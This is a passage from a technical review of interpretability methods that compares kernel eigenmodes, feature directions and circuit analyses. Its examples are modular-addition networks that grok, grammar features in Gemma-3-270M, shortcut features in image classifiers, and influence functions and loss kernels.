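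Initialization and training determine the scale of a trained network's weights. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the squared length of a ReLU unit's incoming weights, including any bias, minus that of its outgoing weights stays at its initial value. Weight decay shrinks this difference towards zero. Since Greenspan and colleagues count training details among the sources of model-natural structure, a tangent mode can qualify as model-natural even though the network's function doesn't determine it. The mode describes how the network would respond to further training. It is less suitable for explaining only the network's current behaviour, because two networks with identical behaviour can have different modes.

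Two methods remove the dependence on scale. Pal and Rai first convert each network to a standard form with a fixed balance between incoming and outgoing weights. The balance depends on a parameter γ between 0 and 1, so different choices of γ can give different modes. They choose γ by how well the resulting statistical model accounts for the training data. *Scale-invariant Bayesian Neural Networks with Connectivity Tangent Kernel* (2022) instead multiplies each derivative in the tangent kernel by its own weight. Rescaling doesn't affect this product, because one factor grows as the other shrinks. But weights equal to zero drop out of the kernel, even though training could still change them.

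### The choice of inputs

Zhao stresses that the empirical kernel depends on the chosen data points as well as on the weights. Suppose a dataset of 20 inputs contains x₁ and x₄ from the four-input example seven times each, and x₂ and x₃ three times each. The network is the same, but the top direction is now (4, 1) instead of (1, 0), and the top mode no longer depends on the first unit alone.

A larger sample reduces the random part of this dependence. As the number of inputs grows, the modes with distinct eigenvalues converge to functions determined by the kernel and the input distribution. A mode computed from a thousand children's stories therefore describes how a language model treats children's stories, and the same model may have quite different modes on computer code. For a claim about what a network learned in training, the training distribution is the most defensible choice, because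 it helped to shape the network.

### Equal eigenvalues and orthogonal modes

When two modes have the same eigenvalue, the kernel determines only the plane they span. In the NNGP example, the two modes with eigenvalue 0.5 could be (1, 0, −1, 0)/√2 and (0, 1, 0, −1)/√2 or, equally well, (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 and (1, −1, −1, 1)/2, and it has no meaning which pair the software returns. Close eigenvalues cause a similar problem, because a small change in the data can mix their modes. Likewise, the unstable directions of sparse autoencoders spanned a reproducible subspace, but the individual directions within it were arbitrary.

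Lin therefore often compares whole subspaces. The score is the sum of the squared inner products between every vector in an orthonormal basis of one subspace and every vector in an orthonormal basis of the other. If two subspaces of the same dimension coincide, the score equals that dimension. For the two pairs of modes above, all four inner products are 0.71 in absolute value, so their squares add up to 2, the score for identical planes. Comparing the modes individually would have shown only a moderate match.

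Even when all the eigenvalues are distinct, the modes may not match individual concepts, because modes must be orthogonal over the dataset and concepts can be correlated. Suppose a layer represents whether a sentence is French and whether it is a question along two orthogonal directions, with values of +1 and −1. The dataset has three French questions, one French statement, one English question and three English statements. The two concepts are correlated because their values match for six of the eight sentences. The activation kernel has two modes with nonzero eigenvalues. The mode with eigenvalue 12 is proportional to "French plus question", so it is positive for French questions, negative for English statements and zero for the other two sentences. The mode with eigenvalue 4 is proportional to "French minus question" and is nonzero only for the French statement and the English question.

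Neither mode matches one of the concepts, although the layer represents each concept perfectly along its own direction. The two modes span the same plane as the two concepts, so a linear probe could recover both concepts. With superposition, even the subspace is less informative. The activation kernel of a layer with d units has at most d modes with nonzero eigenvalues, so a layer that represents more than d concepts can't have a separate mode for each. The eNTK can have as many modes as there are inputs if the network has enough weights, but its modes have to be orthogonal too.

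## Modular addition described in all three ways

Researchers usually study directions, circuits and eigenmodes in different networks trained on different tasks, so the results are hard to compare. Addition modulo p is an exception, because researchers have computed all three on small networks trained for this task and understand the networks' solution well enough to check the results against it.

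To add two numbers modulo p, we add them and keep the remainder after dividing by p, as we do with hours on a clock. For example, 2 + 4 is 1 modulo 5. The network receives two whole numbers a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, and produces a score, or *logit*, for each possible answer c. Researchers train the network on some of the p² possible pairs and test it on the rest.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs for p = 113. It soon answered every training pair correctly but failed on most of the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues first reported such delayed jumps in 2022 and called them *grokking*.

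### Addition as a sum of waves

The trained network scores each answer with a sum of cosine waves:

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Each whole number k is a frequency. For p = 5, a = 2 and b = 4, there are two distinct frequencies:

| c | a + b − c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
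| 4 | 2 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

At the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of 5, so both waves peak. At every other answer, they partly cancel. For any odd p, using all (p − 1)/2 frequencies gives the right answer a score of (p − 1)/2 and every other answer a score of −1/2.

A network can work with fewer waves. For p = 113, a single wave of frequency 1 peaks at the right answer, but only 0.0015 above the neighbouring answers. Nanda's team found that their network used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these waves were equally strong, the right answer would score 5 and no other answer would score above 2.6.

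To compute the score from a and b, the network needs three trigonometric identities, in which w stands for 2πk/p:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The first two multiply quantities that depend on the input, so they require a nonlinear step. In the third, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each answer c, so a weight matrix can compute it.

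### Directions for the waves

The embedding matrix gives each number a vector of 128 entries. Nanda's team took the Fourier transform of this matrix over the numbers. For each frequency w, they multiplied the vector for each number a by cos(wa) and summed the results, then did the same with sin(wa). Only six of the 56 frequencies gave sums of any real size, whereas vectors that varied haphazardly with a would give sums of similar length at every frequency. The later layers made little use of one of those six.

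Each of the five *key frequencies* therefore has two directions in the embedding, one for the cosine and one for the sine. In the plane of these two directions, the numbers lie around a circle, much like the weekdays in Llama. Their order around the circle depends on the frequency. At frequency 14, consecutive numbers are 14/113 of a turn apart.

The MLP contains directions for the sum. Its 512 neurons affect the logits almost entirely through one matrix, the product of the MLP's output matrix and the unembedding. Nanda and colleagues approximated this matrix with ten directions in the space of neuron activations, two per key frequency, and the remainder was less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. Across all pairs, the values of the two directions for frequency 14 were close to 44.1 cos(w(a + b)) and 44.1 sin(w(a + b)). For each of the ten directions, a single wave in a + b explained between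 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance.

These directions are more plausibly the network's own than a probe's direction is, because they come from the weights that the network uses to produce its output, although the analyst chose to look for waves. The weights determine a plane for each of the five frequencies, but the choice of the two directions within each plane is a convention, because rotating them, and rotating cos(wc) and sin(wc) to match, gives exactly the same matrix.

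### Which layer computes which identity

The circuit account adds the order of the computation:

| Part of the network | What it computes at each key frequency |
| --- | --- |
| Embedding | cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb), sin(wb) |
| Attention and MLP | cos(w(a + b)), sin(w(a + b)) |
| MLP output and unembedding | cos(w(a + b − c)) for every c, added up over the frequencies |

Two of the four attention heads approximately compute products of sines and cosines at a single frequency, and the other two mostly enlarge the embeddings. For 433 of the 512 MLP neurons, a quadratic polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. The team assigned each of these neurons to the frequency that fit it best. The 44 neurons assigned to frequency 14 affect the logits only through cos(wc) and sin(wc) at that frequency, and the same pattern holds for the other groups.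 From the MLP onwards, the circuit therefore consists largely of five parallel parts that combine at the logits.

To test this account, the team replaced parts of the computation with what the formulas predict, instead of patching in activations from other inputs:

| Change | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their polynomials | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the waves in a + b at the key frequencies in the MLP | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
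| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions from the MLP | 5.27 |

Several of these changes reduced the loss, but the original loss already corresponds to a probability of about 0.9999998 for the right answer, so the reductions show only that the discarded parts interfered slightly. The last row is much stronger evidence, because without the ten directions the network's loss was higher than the 4.73 that results from guessing uniformly among 113 answers. The directions are thus both sufficient and necessary, which rules out a second, independent pathway like those in the small XOR networks.

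The account leaves 79 neurons without a good description, and it fits polynomials to the other neurons without deriving them from the ReLU. It also took a lot of manual work, as Nanda's team acknowledges, and the network performs only one task.

### What happens before the jump

The team used the key frequencies to follow the circuit through training. They measured the loss with only those frequencies kept in the logits (*restricted* loss) and the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed (*excluded* loss).

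For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training pairs without using the key frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, it shifted from memorised answers to the wave computation. The excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, although the ordinary training and test losses hardly changed. The test loss dropped suddenly only after epoch 9,400, as weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, removed what remained of the memorised solution. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the networks didn't grok.

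The circuit therefore formed thousands of epochs before it showed in test accuracy. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorised solution interfering with the general one. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also finds three stages in two-layer networks, with weight decay pruning the frequencies that the final solution doesn't use. Both of Nanda's measures require the final network's frequencies, so researchers can use them to explain a jump afterwards but not to predict when it will happen.

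### Two blocks of eigenmodes

Lin computed the eNTK, the kernel built from gradients with respect to the weights, for a simpler network with one hidden layer of 512 units that square their inputs. Lin trained the network on 70% of the 841 pairs for p = 29, and it grokked at around epoch 90.

The solution was already known. In *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), Gromov had worked out weights that solve the task, and they are cosines. A unit's incoming weights trace one wave over a and another over b, so the unit squares the sum of two cosines:

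(cos x + cos y)² = 1 + ½cos 2x + ½cos 2y + cos(x + y) + cos(x − y)

Here x is wa plus a constant, and y is wb plus another constant, so squaring produces waves in a, b, a + b and a − b. The outgoing weights make the waves in a + b reinforce each other over all the units and the rest cancel. With 14 frequencies and a cosine and sine for each, there are 28 waves of each of the four kinds.

The eNTK's spectrum contains two blocks of 56 modes, each followed by a steep drop in eigenvalue. Lin scored the overlap of each block with each family as a sum of squared inner products, so a score of 28 means the block contains the whole family.

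| | Waves in a | Waves in a + b | Random control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First block | 27.54 | 0.13 | 1.83 |
| Second block | 0.27 | 26.53 | 1.80 |

Lin concludes that the first block contains the waves in a and b, and the second contains those in a + b and a − b. The control scores are close to the expected score for a random 56-dimensional subspace of an 841-dimensional space, which is 56 × 28/841, or 1.86.

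The individual modes don't match individual waves. Adding 1 to a in every pair, modulo 29, only reorders the full dataset, so a kernel with the same symmetry can't distinguish a cosine from a shifted copy of it. The eigenvalues within a block are also nearly equal, so the software returns an almost arbitrary rotation of the waves. Lin recovered single waves by searching each block for the functions that vary most smoothly as the inputs increase. This search requires knowing that the numbers lie on a circle and which families to look for.

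### A match before training

The first block was present before the network had learned anything. Lin attributes this to the first layer's kernel, which contains the inner product of the two inputs. Each input is a list of zeros with a single 1 for a and a single 1 for b, so the inner product is 2 for identical pairs, 1 for pairs that share only a or only b, and 0 for all others.

We can take this further. Averaged over random weights, the first layer's kernel for one output is proportional to the square of that inner product, so its values are in the ratio 4 to 1 to 0. For p = 29, this matrix has three distinct eigenvalues:

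| Eigenvalue, up to scale | Number of modes | Functions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 1 | the constant |
| 31 | 56 | functions of a alone or b alone, with average zero, and their sums |
| 2 | 784 | everything else |

The block of 56 follows from the architecture and the input encoding. Neither depends on the task, so an untrained network about to learn multiplication would have the same block.

The 28 waves in the variable a span all functions of a with average zero, so a function such as "1 if a is 7, otherwise 0", with its average subtracted, fits into the first block as well as a cosine does. The score of 27.54 is therefore evidence that the block contains functions of a, but not that waves are the right way to describe them.

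The waves in a + b likewise span every function of the sum with average zero, but here the match is evidence about learning. Any such function gives (3, 4) and (20, 16) the same value, because both add up to 7 modulo 29. The average first-layer kernel of an untrained network assigns these pairs no similarity, because they have no number in common. According to Lin, the second block formed during training, and its eigenvalues changed most sharply around the onset of grokking.

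Lin's experiment doesn't explain why the kernel keeps changing after the network has fitted its training data. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, propose that weight decay is responsible. It prevents an exact fit, and it leaves the largest relative errors along modes with small eigenvalues. If multiplying all weights by s multiplies the output by s^D, and the kernel is roughly constant, then the fraction of the target that remains as error along a mode is

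Dλ / (Λ + Dλ)

where Λ is the mode's eigenvalue and λ is the strength of weight decay, suitably normalised. If Dλ is 0.02, a mode with eigenvalue 1 retains 2% of its target as error, while a mode with eigenvalue 0.02 retains half. In their theory, the remaining error strengthens the kernel along the waves that the task requires, until the network can answer new pairs.

The theory predicts that the delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay. Pracher and colleagues observed this relationship in a large grid of small ReLU networks and in a transformer. But they point out that linear models with fixed features can grok on a similar timescale, so the timing doesn't prove that a changing kernel is the cause. The theory also assumes, without proof, that errors strengthen the kernel along the relevant waves. Gromov's observation that infinitely wide networks in the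 lazy regime don't grok this task is better evidence that the kernel has to change.

### Eigenmodes of a transformer

Lin also trained a one-layer transformer like Nanda's, but with p = 29 and 256 MLP neurons. In the run Lin analysed most closely, the embedding had two key frequencies, 1 and 12, so a family of waves has only four members, a cosine and a sine at each frequency. Lin used a separate kernel for each layer because the layers' eigenvalues differed by orders of magnitude and the largest would have dominated a joint kernel.

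| Weights used for the kernel | Top five modes | Next four modes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention (value and output matrices) | waves in a and b | – |
| MLP input matrix | waves in a and b | – |
| MLP output matrix | waves in a and b | waves in a + b |
| Unembedding | waves in a + b | waves in a and b |

Each of the six groups scored between 3.86 and 3.97 out of 4 with its listed family, and at most 0.12 with any other. The random control never exceeded 0.16. Each top group has five modes rather than four, and Lin suspects that a roughly constant mode is mixed in with the waves.

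This result is better evidence for waves than the one from the quadratic network, because four waves don't span all functions of a + b. Five random directions in the 28-dimensional space of such functions would score only 5 × 4/28, or 0.71, on average. The layers' modes therefore reflect the particular frequencies this network had learned.

Four further runs gave weaker matches after a fixed 4,000 epochs:

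| Key frequencies | Test accuracy | Attention, waves in a and b | MLP output (second group), waves in a + b | Unembedding (first group), waves in a + b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 96.9% | 6.65 of 8 | 4.35 of 8 | 6.41 of 8 |
| 4 | 67.0% | 5.03 of 8 | 3.43 of 8 | 4.36 of 8 |
| 2 | 100% | 3.73 of 4 | 2.70 of 4 | 3.94 of 4 |
| 3 | 91.9% | 4.65 of 6 | 2.30 of 6 | 4.26 of 6 |

The pattern recurs, and Lin considers it robust, but the MLP's second group often matches poorly, and some runs lack clear gaps between the eigenvalues. In the attention and unembedding columns, the weakest match comes from the network with the lowest test accuracy, which may not have finished learning.

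### Where the three accounts meet and part

Some of these eigenmodes are equivalent to directions. For each output, the kernels for the unembedding and the MLP output matrix are activation kernels up to a constant factor, so four of the six groups are principal components computed without subtracting the mean. Only the kernels for attention and the MLP input involve gradients that vary with the input in a way that could add something to PCA.

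The order of the modes is a more serious problem. In the MLP output kernel, the top five modes follow a and b separately, and the waves in a + b come after them. Nanda's team found that keeping *only* the waves in a + b in their network's MLP lowered the loss. If Lin's transformer works in the same way, an analyst who kept only the top five modes would discard the waves that determine the answer. The quadratic network's second block has a similar problem, since waves in a − b are prominent there although they cancel in the output.

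Only the circuit account explains how the network gets from waves in a and b to waves in a + b, and its ablations show which waves the answer depends on. The directions made those ablations possible by specifying what to remove from the activations. The eigenmodes give a description that doesn't change when a layer is rotated. We can also compare the kernel before and after training to separate what the architecture and inputs supply from what training adds.

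None of the three approaches was enough on its own to discover the algorithm. Nanda's team used a Fourier transform to find the directions after one member noticed that the activations were periodic. Lin knew from their work and Gromov's which families to compare with each block. Without that knowledge, the quadratic network's kernel would have yielded two 56-dimensional spaces with nearly arbitrary axes.

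The waves depend heavily on the task. Mallinar et al. (2025), in *Emergence in Non-Neural Models*, found that a learning method without a neural network or gradient descent also groks modular arithmetic. The features it learns are matrices built from blocks in which each row is a shifted copy of the one before, and Fourier waves describe this structure naturally. Neural networks learned features of the same kind. *A Toy Model of Universality* notes that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition, so we shouldn't expect them in networks trained on unrelated problems.

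But the task doesn't determine which frequencies a network uses. Kunin and colleagues' network learned waves in order of their strength in the target. Here the target for each pair is a single 1 among zeros, which contains every frequency with equal strength, so Lin's transformers settled on different frequencies with different random seeds. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) found that models that grokked and models that learned steadily had the same features but could encode them with very different efficiency.

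## Kernel eigenmodes in language and image models

For modular addition, Lin could compare the eNTK's modes with waves that earlier researchers had identified. Nobody has a similar list of known features for a language model or an image classifier, so researchers have to compare the modes with labels from another source or look at the inputs on which a mode takes its largest values. They also have to compute the modes of a much larger network.

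### Computing modes without storing the matrix

The Lanczos algorithm needs only the products of the kernel K with a series of vectors, so it avoids storing the Jacobian. Each multiplication by K scales a vector's component along every mode by that mode's eigenvalue, so the modes with large eigenvalues dominate after repeated multiplication. For the two-unit network, K turns (1, 0) into (15, 12) and then into (369, 360), which is almost proportional to the top mode (1, 1). The Lanczos algorithm keeps all the vectors in this sequence, makes them orthogonal, and finds the combinations that come closest to being eigenvectors of K. It therefore finds many top modes in a single run.

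In each product J(Jᵀq), the vector Jᵀq is the sum of the inputs' gradients, weighted by the entries of q. Multiplying it by J gives the rate at which each output changes as the network's weights move along that vector. For q = (1, 0), the vector is A's gradient, and its inner products with the gradients of A and B are 15 and 12.

A language model's vocabulary causes a further problem. Lin studied Gemma-3-270M, a small open model from Google with 18 layers and 262,144 tokens in its vocabulary. On 1,024 inputs, a mode of the full kernel would have one entry per input and token, or 268 million entries. But the model computes all its token scores from a final hidden vector r with only 640 entries, by multiplying r by the unembedding matrix U. The output kernel is therefore UK_rUᵀ, where K_r is the corresponding kernel for the entries of r and U acts on each input separately. Lin works with a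 smaller matrix that has the same nonzero eigenvalues:

K̃ = S^½ K_r S^½, where S = UᵀU

Suppose r is a single number, there is one input, and the two token scores are 3r and 4r. If K_r is k, the output kernel has 9k and 16k on its diagonal and 12k off it, so its eigenvalues are 25k and 0. K̃ is also 25k, because UᵀU is 9 + 16 = 25. The method is exact, and it reduces a mode of Gemma's kernel to 1,024 × 640 entries, or about 655,000. The factor S weights changes in r by how much they change the token scores.

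### Grammar features in Gemma

Lin used 64-token passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written in a small child's vocabulary. For each of eight parts of speech, Lin drew 128 passages for which both the next word in the story and the model's predicted word belonged to that part of speech. A program called Stanza labelled the parts of speech, along with properties of the predicted words such as past tense. Lin kept the properties that applied to at least 30 passages and 12 different words, and dropped any that nearly duplicated another label.

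At each layer, Lin computed the top 25 modes of the kernel for the output matrix of the MLP. Each mode gives every passage 640 numbers, one for each entry of r. To get a single score per passage, Lin applied a singular value decomposition to each mode's table of numbers and kept the largest component, which contained most of the mode. The baseline used the same number of candidates, the top 25 principal components of the residual stream at every layer.

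For each grammar label, Lin chose the best candidate on a random half of the passages and tested it on the other half. The test score is the AUROC, the probability that a passage with the label scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Lin repeated the experiment on three more random draws of passages.

| Label of the predicted word | Best eNTK mode | Best principal component | Difference | Draws in which the eNTK mode won |
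| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adverb | 0.838 | 0.789 | 0.049 | 4 of 4 |
| Conjunction | 0.850 | 0.797 | 0.053 | 3 of 4 |
| Determiner | 0.758 | 0.717 | 0.041 | 4 of 4 |
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 | 0.030 | 4 of 4 |
| Pronoun | 0.803 | 0.752 | 0.051 | 4 of 4 |
| Proper noun | 0.943 | 0.922 | 0.021 | 4 of 4 |
| Punctuation | 0.889 | 0.864 | 0.025 | 2 of 4 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 | 0.034 | 4 of 4 |
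| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 | 0.080 | 3 of 4 |
| Singular | 0.806 | 0.732 | 0.073 | 4 of 4 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 | −0.018 | 2 of 4 |
| Past tense | 0.957 | 0.951 | 0.007 | 4 of 4 |
| Finite verb | 0.988 | 0.980 | 0.008 | 4 of 4 |
| Infinitive | 0.9995 | 0.983 | 0.016 | 3 of 3 |

The eNTK modes scored higher in 49 of the 55 comparisons, by about 0.03 on average. A single difference of this size means little, because the test half has only about 64 passages for each part of speech, and a score near 0.84 therefore has a standard error of about 0.03. The consistency across draws is better evidence, although many labels overlap and the 55 comparisons are far from independent.

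It is less clear that the gradients explain the advantage. The kernel for an MLP's output matrix combines the similarity of the activations inside the MLP with the sensitivity of the token scores, whereas the baseline uses activations from the residual stream. Principal components of the MLP's hidden activations would be a fairer baseline, because the two methods would then differ only in the gradients.

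The labels may also favour the eNTK because they describe the word the model is about to predict, and the eNTK is built from the gradients of the token scores. The best modes all came from layers 11 to 17, close to the output. The principal components of the token scores and the last word of the passage would both be useful additional baselines. Fourteen of the 20 passages that score highest on a mode Lin presents as a noun mode end in "the". Fifteen of the top 20 for an infinitive mode end in "to", but the other five end in phrases like "didn't" and "you can". That mode therefore groups different words with the same grammatical effect, which a detector for "to" would not do.

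Lin chose the labels and then searched 450 candidates for the best match to each. The experiment shows that some top modes follow grammar, but it does not show how many of the 450 a person could interpret without the labels. Lin also did not compare the results with an untrained network, even though one block of modes in Lin's modular-addition network matched known features before any training.

Lin did not compare the modes with a sparse autoencoder because the passages contain only about 65,000 tokens, probably too few to train one. Needing so little data is an advantage of the eNTK. But a researcher could still apply an autoencoder trained on other text to the same passages and test its directions against the same labels.

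### How one could test a mode causally

Lin acknowledges that the results are correlational, since no experiment changed the model and measured the effect. An obvious intervention, moving the weights slightly along a mode's weight direction Jᵀψ, would not show whether the network currently uses that mode. To first order, it changes the outputs by JJᵀψ = λψ, a multiple of the mode itself, so every mode with a nonzero eigenvalue would produce this effect.

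Removing the component that the weights already have along that direction would be more informative. In the two-unit network, the six weights are (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, −1). The mode with eigenvalue 27 is paired with the weight direction (1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1). The weights have no component along this direction, so the removal changes nothing. The mode with eigenvalue 3 is paired with (1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1). Removing the weights' component along this direction changes the outputs on A and B from 1 and −1 to about −0.11 and 0.11.

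In this example, ablation identifies the mode that makes up the output, while selecting by eigenvalue gives the wrong one. In Gemma, one could remove the infinitive mode's component from an MLP's output matrix and check whether this harms predictions of infinitives more than other predictions. Removing components of the same size along random directions would be a control.

### Shortcuts in image classifiers

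With image classifiers, researchers can build a misleading pattern into the training data and look for it among the modes. In the Waterbirds dataset, 95% of waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of landbirds in front of land. A network can do well in training by classifying the background, but this *shortcut* fails on a landbird photographed by a lake. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) argue in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that shortcuts tend to be the modes with the largest eigenvalues.

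They prove this for wide linear networks, whose tangent kernel is proportional to the inner product of the two inputs. Suppose the images form two groups with 95% and 5% of the data, the group means are orthogonal vectors of length 1, and the images vary around their means with variance 0.1 in every direction. The eigenvalue for each group's direction is the variance plus the group's share of the data, which is 1.05 for the large group and 0.15 for the small one. The network therefore learns the large group's direction much faster.

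The imbalance persists after training. If the network minimises the squared error, it gives the two directions weights of 0.95/1.05 = 0.90 and 0.05/0.15 = 0.33. If the variance were only 0.001, the weights would be almost equal, at 1.00 and 0.98. Lim and colleagues conclude that variation within groups lets common patterns keep their greater influence. They also point out that longer mean vectors raise the eigenvalue but can lower the weight, so a feature with a larger eigenvalue doesn't always have more influence after training.

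In the linear case, the tangent modes are the principal components of the images, computed without subtracting the mean, so the proof doesn't show any advantage over PCA. The experiments on nonlinear networks are more relevant to that question. The researchers split the output of a small convolutional network into one part per mode and mapped which pixels each part depended on. The parts with large eigenvalues depended on the background in Waterbirds and, in a set of handwritten digits, on a small patch the researchers had added to one corner.

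This method builds on work by Tsilivis and Kempe. Lin names their 2022 study and another by Loo and colleagues as the closest predecessors of the Gemma experiment. Both studies displayed kernel eigenvectors of small image models in research on adversarial training, which trains a network on images with tiny changes designed to cause mistakes.

To measure how well a set of labels g matches the top modes, Lim and colleagues use a score they call *availability*:

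A = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖)

Here ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. For the two-unit network, availability is 0.99 for the labels (1, 1) and 0.11 for the labels (1, −1). When the researchers enlarged the patch in the digit images from one pixel to seven by seven pixels, the availability of the patch labels rose, as their theory predicts.

The results on photographs are weaker. The team fine-tuned a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier pretrained on ImageNet. On Waterbirds, the shortcut labels had higher availability than the true labels by only 0.015 ± 0.045 with the usual cross-entropy loss and 0.018 ± 0.008 with squared error. The team had also chosen the shortcut labels by looking at the network's predictions, so a match with the kernel confirms that the kernel reflects what the network learned, but doesn't show that someone could have discovered the shortcut from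 the modes alone.

A dataset of dogs and cats, with fur colour as the shortcut, gave the opposite result. In the network pretrained on ImageNet, which includes dogs and cats, the true labels had higher availability and the predictions relied more on the animal than on the colour. Without pretraining, the shortcut labels had higher availability early and late in training. These results support the link between the top modes and what a network learns, but a top mode isn't necessarily a shortcut.

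### Comparing gradients and influence

The eNTK is one of several functions that compare two inputs through the weights. Others use the loss ℓ, and a related one compares an input with a component C of the network:

| Function | What it compares | Formula, up to sign and scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| eNTK | output gradients on two inputs | g(x)·g(x′) |
| Gradient similarity | loss gradients on two examples | ∇ℓ·∇ℓ′ |
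| Influence function | a training example and the loss on another example | ∇ℓᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ′ |
| Loss kernel | changes in two examples' losses as the weights vary | Cov(ℓ, ℓ′) |
| Susceptibility | changes in one example's loss and in a quantity φ tied to C | Cov(φ, ℓ) |

In 2023, Michaud and colleagues looked for the discrete units, or *quanta*, that they proposed make up a model's abilities. They computed the gradient of a model's loss on each of many tokens in context, then grouped tokens whose gradients pointed in similar directions. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that Michaud's team noted most clusters involved predictions of the same token. One exception was a cluster of line breaks in text with a fixed line length. Predicting these requires something like counting characters. Marks and colleagues, who study circuits, later used such clusters to choose behaviours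 to explain.

A loss gradient is a sum of output gradients, each weighted by how much that output affects the loss. The similarity between loss gradients is therefore closely related to the eNTK. However, examples with almost no error have tiny gradients, so they contribute little unless one first scales all gradients to the same length.

Influence functions measure how the loss on one example would change if training gave slightly more weight to another. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the examples add up to zero. Giving example i an extra weight ε adds ε∇ℓᵢ to that sum, and the minimum moves by −εH⁻¹∇ℓᵢ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The inner product with the gradient of another example gives the influence of i on j:

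−∇ℓⱼᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

The Hessian H of a neural network's loss usually cannot be inverted, because the weights can move in some directions without changing the loss. The usual remedy is *damping*, which replaces H with H + γI for a small number γ.

Although influence functions and the eNTK both compare gradients, they rank patterns differently. When errors are small and the loss is half the squared error, H is approximately JᵀJ. Its eigenvalues are those of the eNTK, so the inverse divides each weight direction by the same factor that made it prominent. With damping, a tangent mode with eigenvalue λ gets the weight λ/(λ + γ) instead of λ. For the two-unit network and γ = 1:

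| | Weight of mode (1, 1) | Weight of mode (1, −1) | Value for A and B, relative to A with itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| eNTK | 27 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Damped influence, ignoring the errors | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.125 |

The order of the modes stays the same, but the large gap between them nearly disappears. A and B, which look very similar under the eNTK, are almost unrelated under the influence function. Lin therefore warns that the success of influence functions on large language models (Grosse et al., 2023) isn't direct evidence for the top modes of the eNTK.

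The flattening also makes the result depend less on the scale of the weights. Rescaling the first unit by 10 multiplies the eNTK's values on A and B by roughly 7 to 27, but changes the damped influence values only from 0.86, 0.11 and 0.86 to 0.95, 0.09 and 0.83.

### Sampling nearby weights

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the Hessian by sampling weights near the trained weights w*. The sampler starts at w* and takes many small gradient steps with random noise added, while a penalty of (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² keeps the sampled weights w close to w*. The influence of one example on another is minus the covariance of their losses across the samples. If the same weight changes raise both losses, emphasizing one example more in training should lower the loss on the other. To first order, this agrees with damped influence, but it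 also captures higher-order terms of the loss that the Hessian misses.

Researchers can test influence estimates by retraining the model. Kreer and colleagues retrained small classifiers on many random subsets of the CIFAR-10 images and correlated the actual losses with the predicted losses. Their method performed about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation of the classical formula, and slightly better when the subsets came from a small pool of images. It did worse than EK-FAC on a language model with 14 million weights, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling. They also applied the method to a language model with 2.8 billion weights, without retraining it. Pairs of tokens with strongly correlated losses in that model included "She" and the French "elle", and "3" and "three".

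Retraining tests whether one example affects another through training, but not whether an eigenmode of the influence matrix is a unit of computation, because two examples could influence each other through several mechanisms at once.

*The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) uses the same covariance, without the minus sign, to measure the similarity between any two inputs. If two tasks depend on separate sets of weights and the loss is a sum of one term for each set, the covariance between examples from different tasks should be zero. To test this, the researchers trained a two-layer transformer on both addition and division modulo 97, with separate tokens for each task. The inputs formed two clear clusters and a small third one containing the trivial divisions 0/b. The covariances between tasks were close to zero, which agrees with the theory, although the researchers had no independent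 proof that the network used separate mechanisms.

They then computed the kernel for Inception-v1, an older image classifier, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. A map that placed similar images close together separated animals from objects, and within the animals it had regions for dogs, primates, birds and insects. This arrangement broadly matched WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. The researchers ignored direct links between images with the same label when drawing the map, so that those links could not produce the pattern on their own.

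The kernel showed no coherent structure before training. During training, animals separated from objects first, and groups such as dogs appeared later. The pattern therefore depends on what the network learned and not only on the photographs, although related animals look alike and any reasonable measure of visual similarity might recover part of the hierarchy. Adam and colleagues present the kernel as a way to find hypotheses, because it measures correlation and its values depend on γ. They mostly used maps and nearest neighbours instead of eigenmodes, so their results better support comparing inputs through the weights than treating eigenmodes as features.

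### Linking inputs to components

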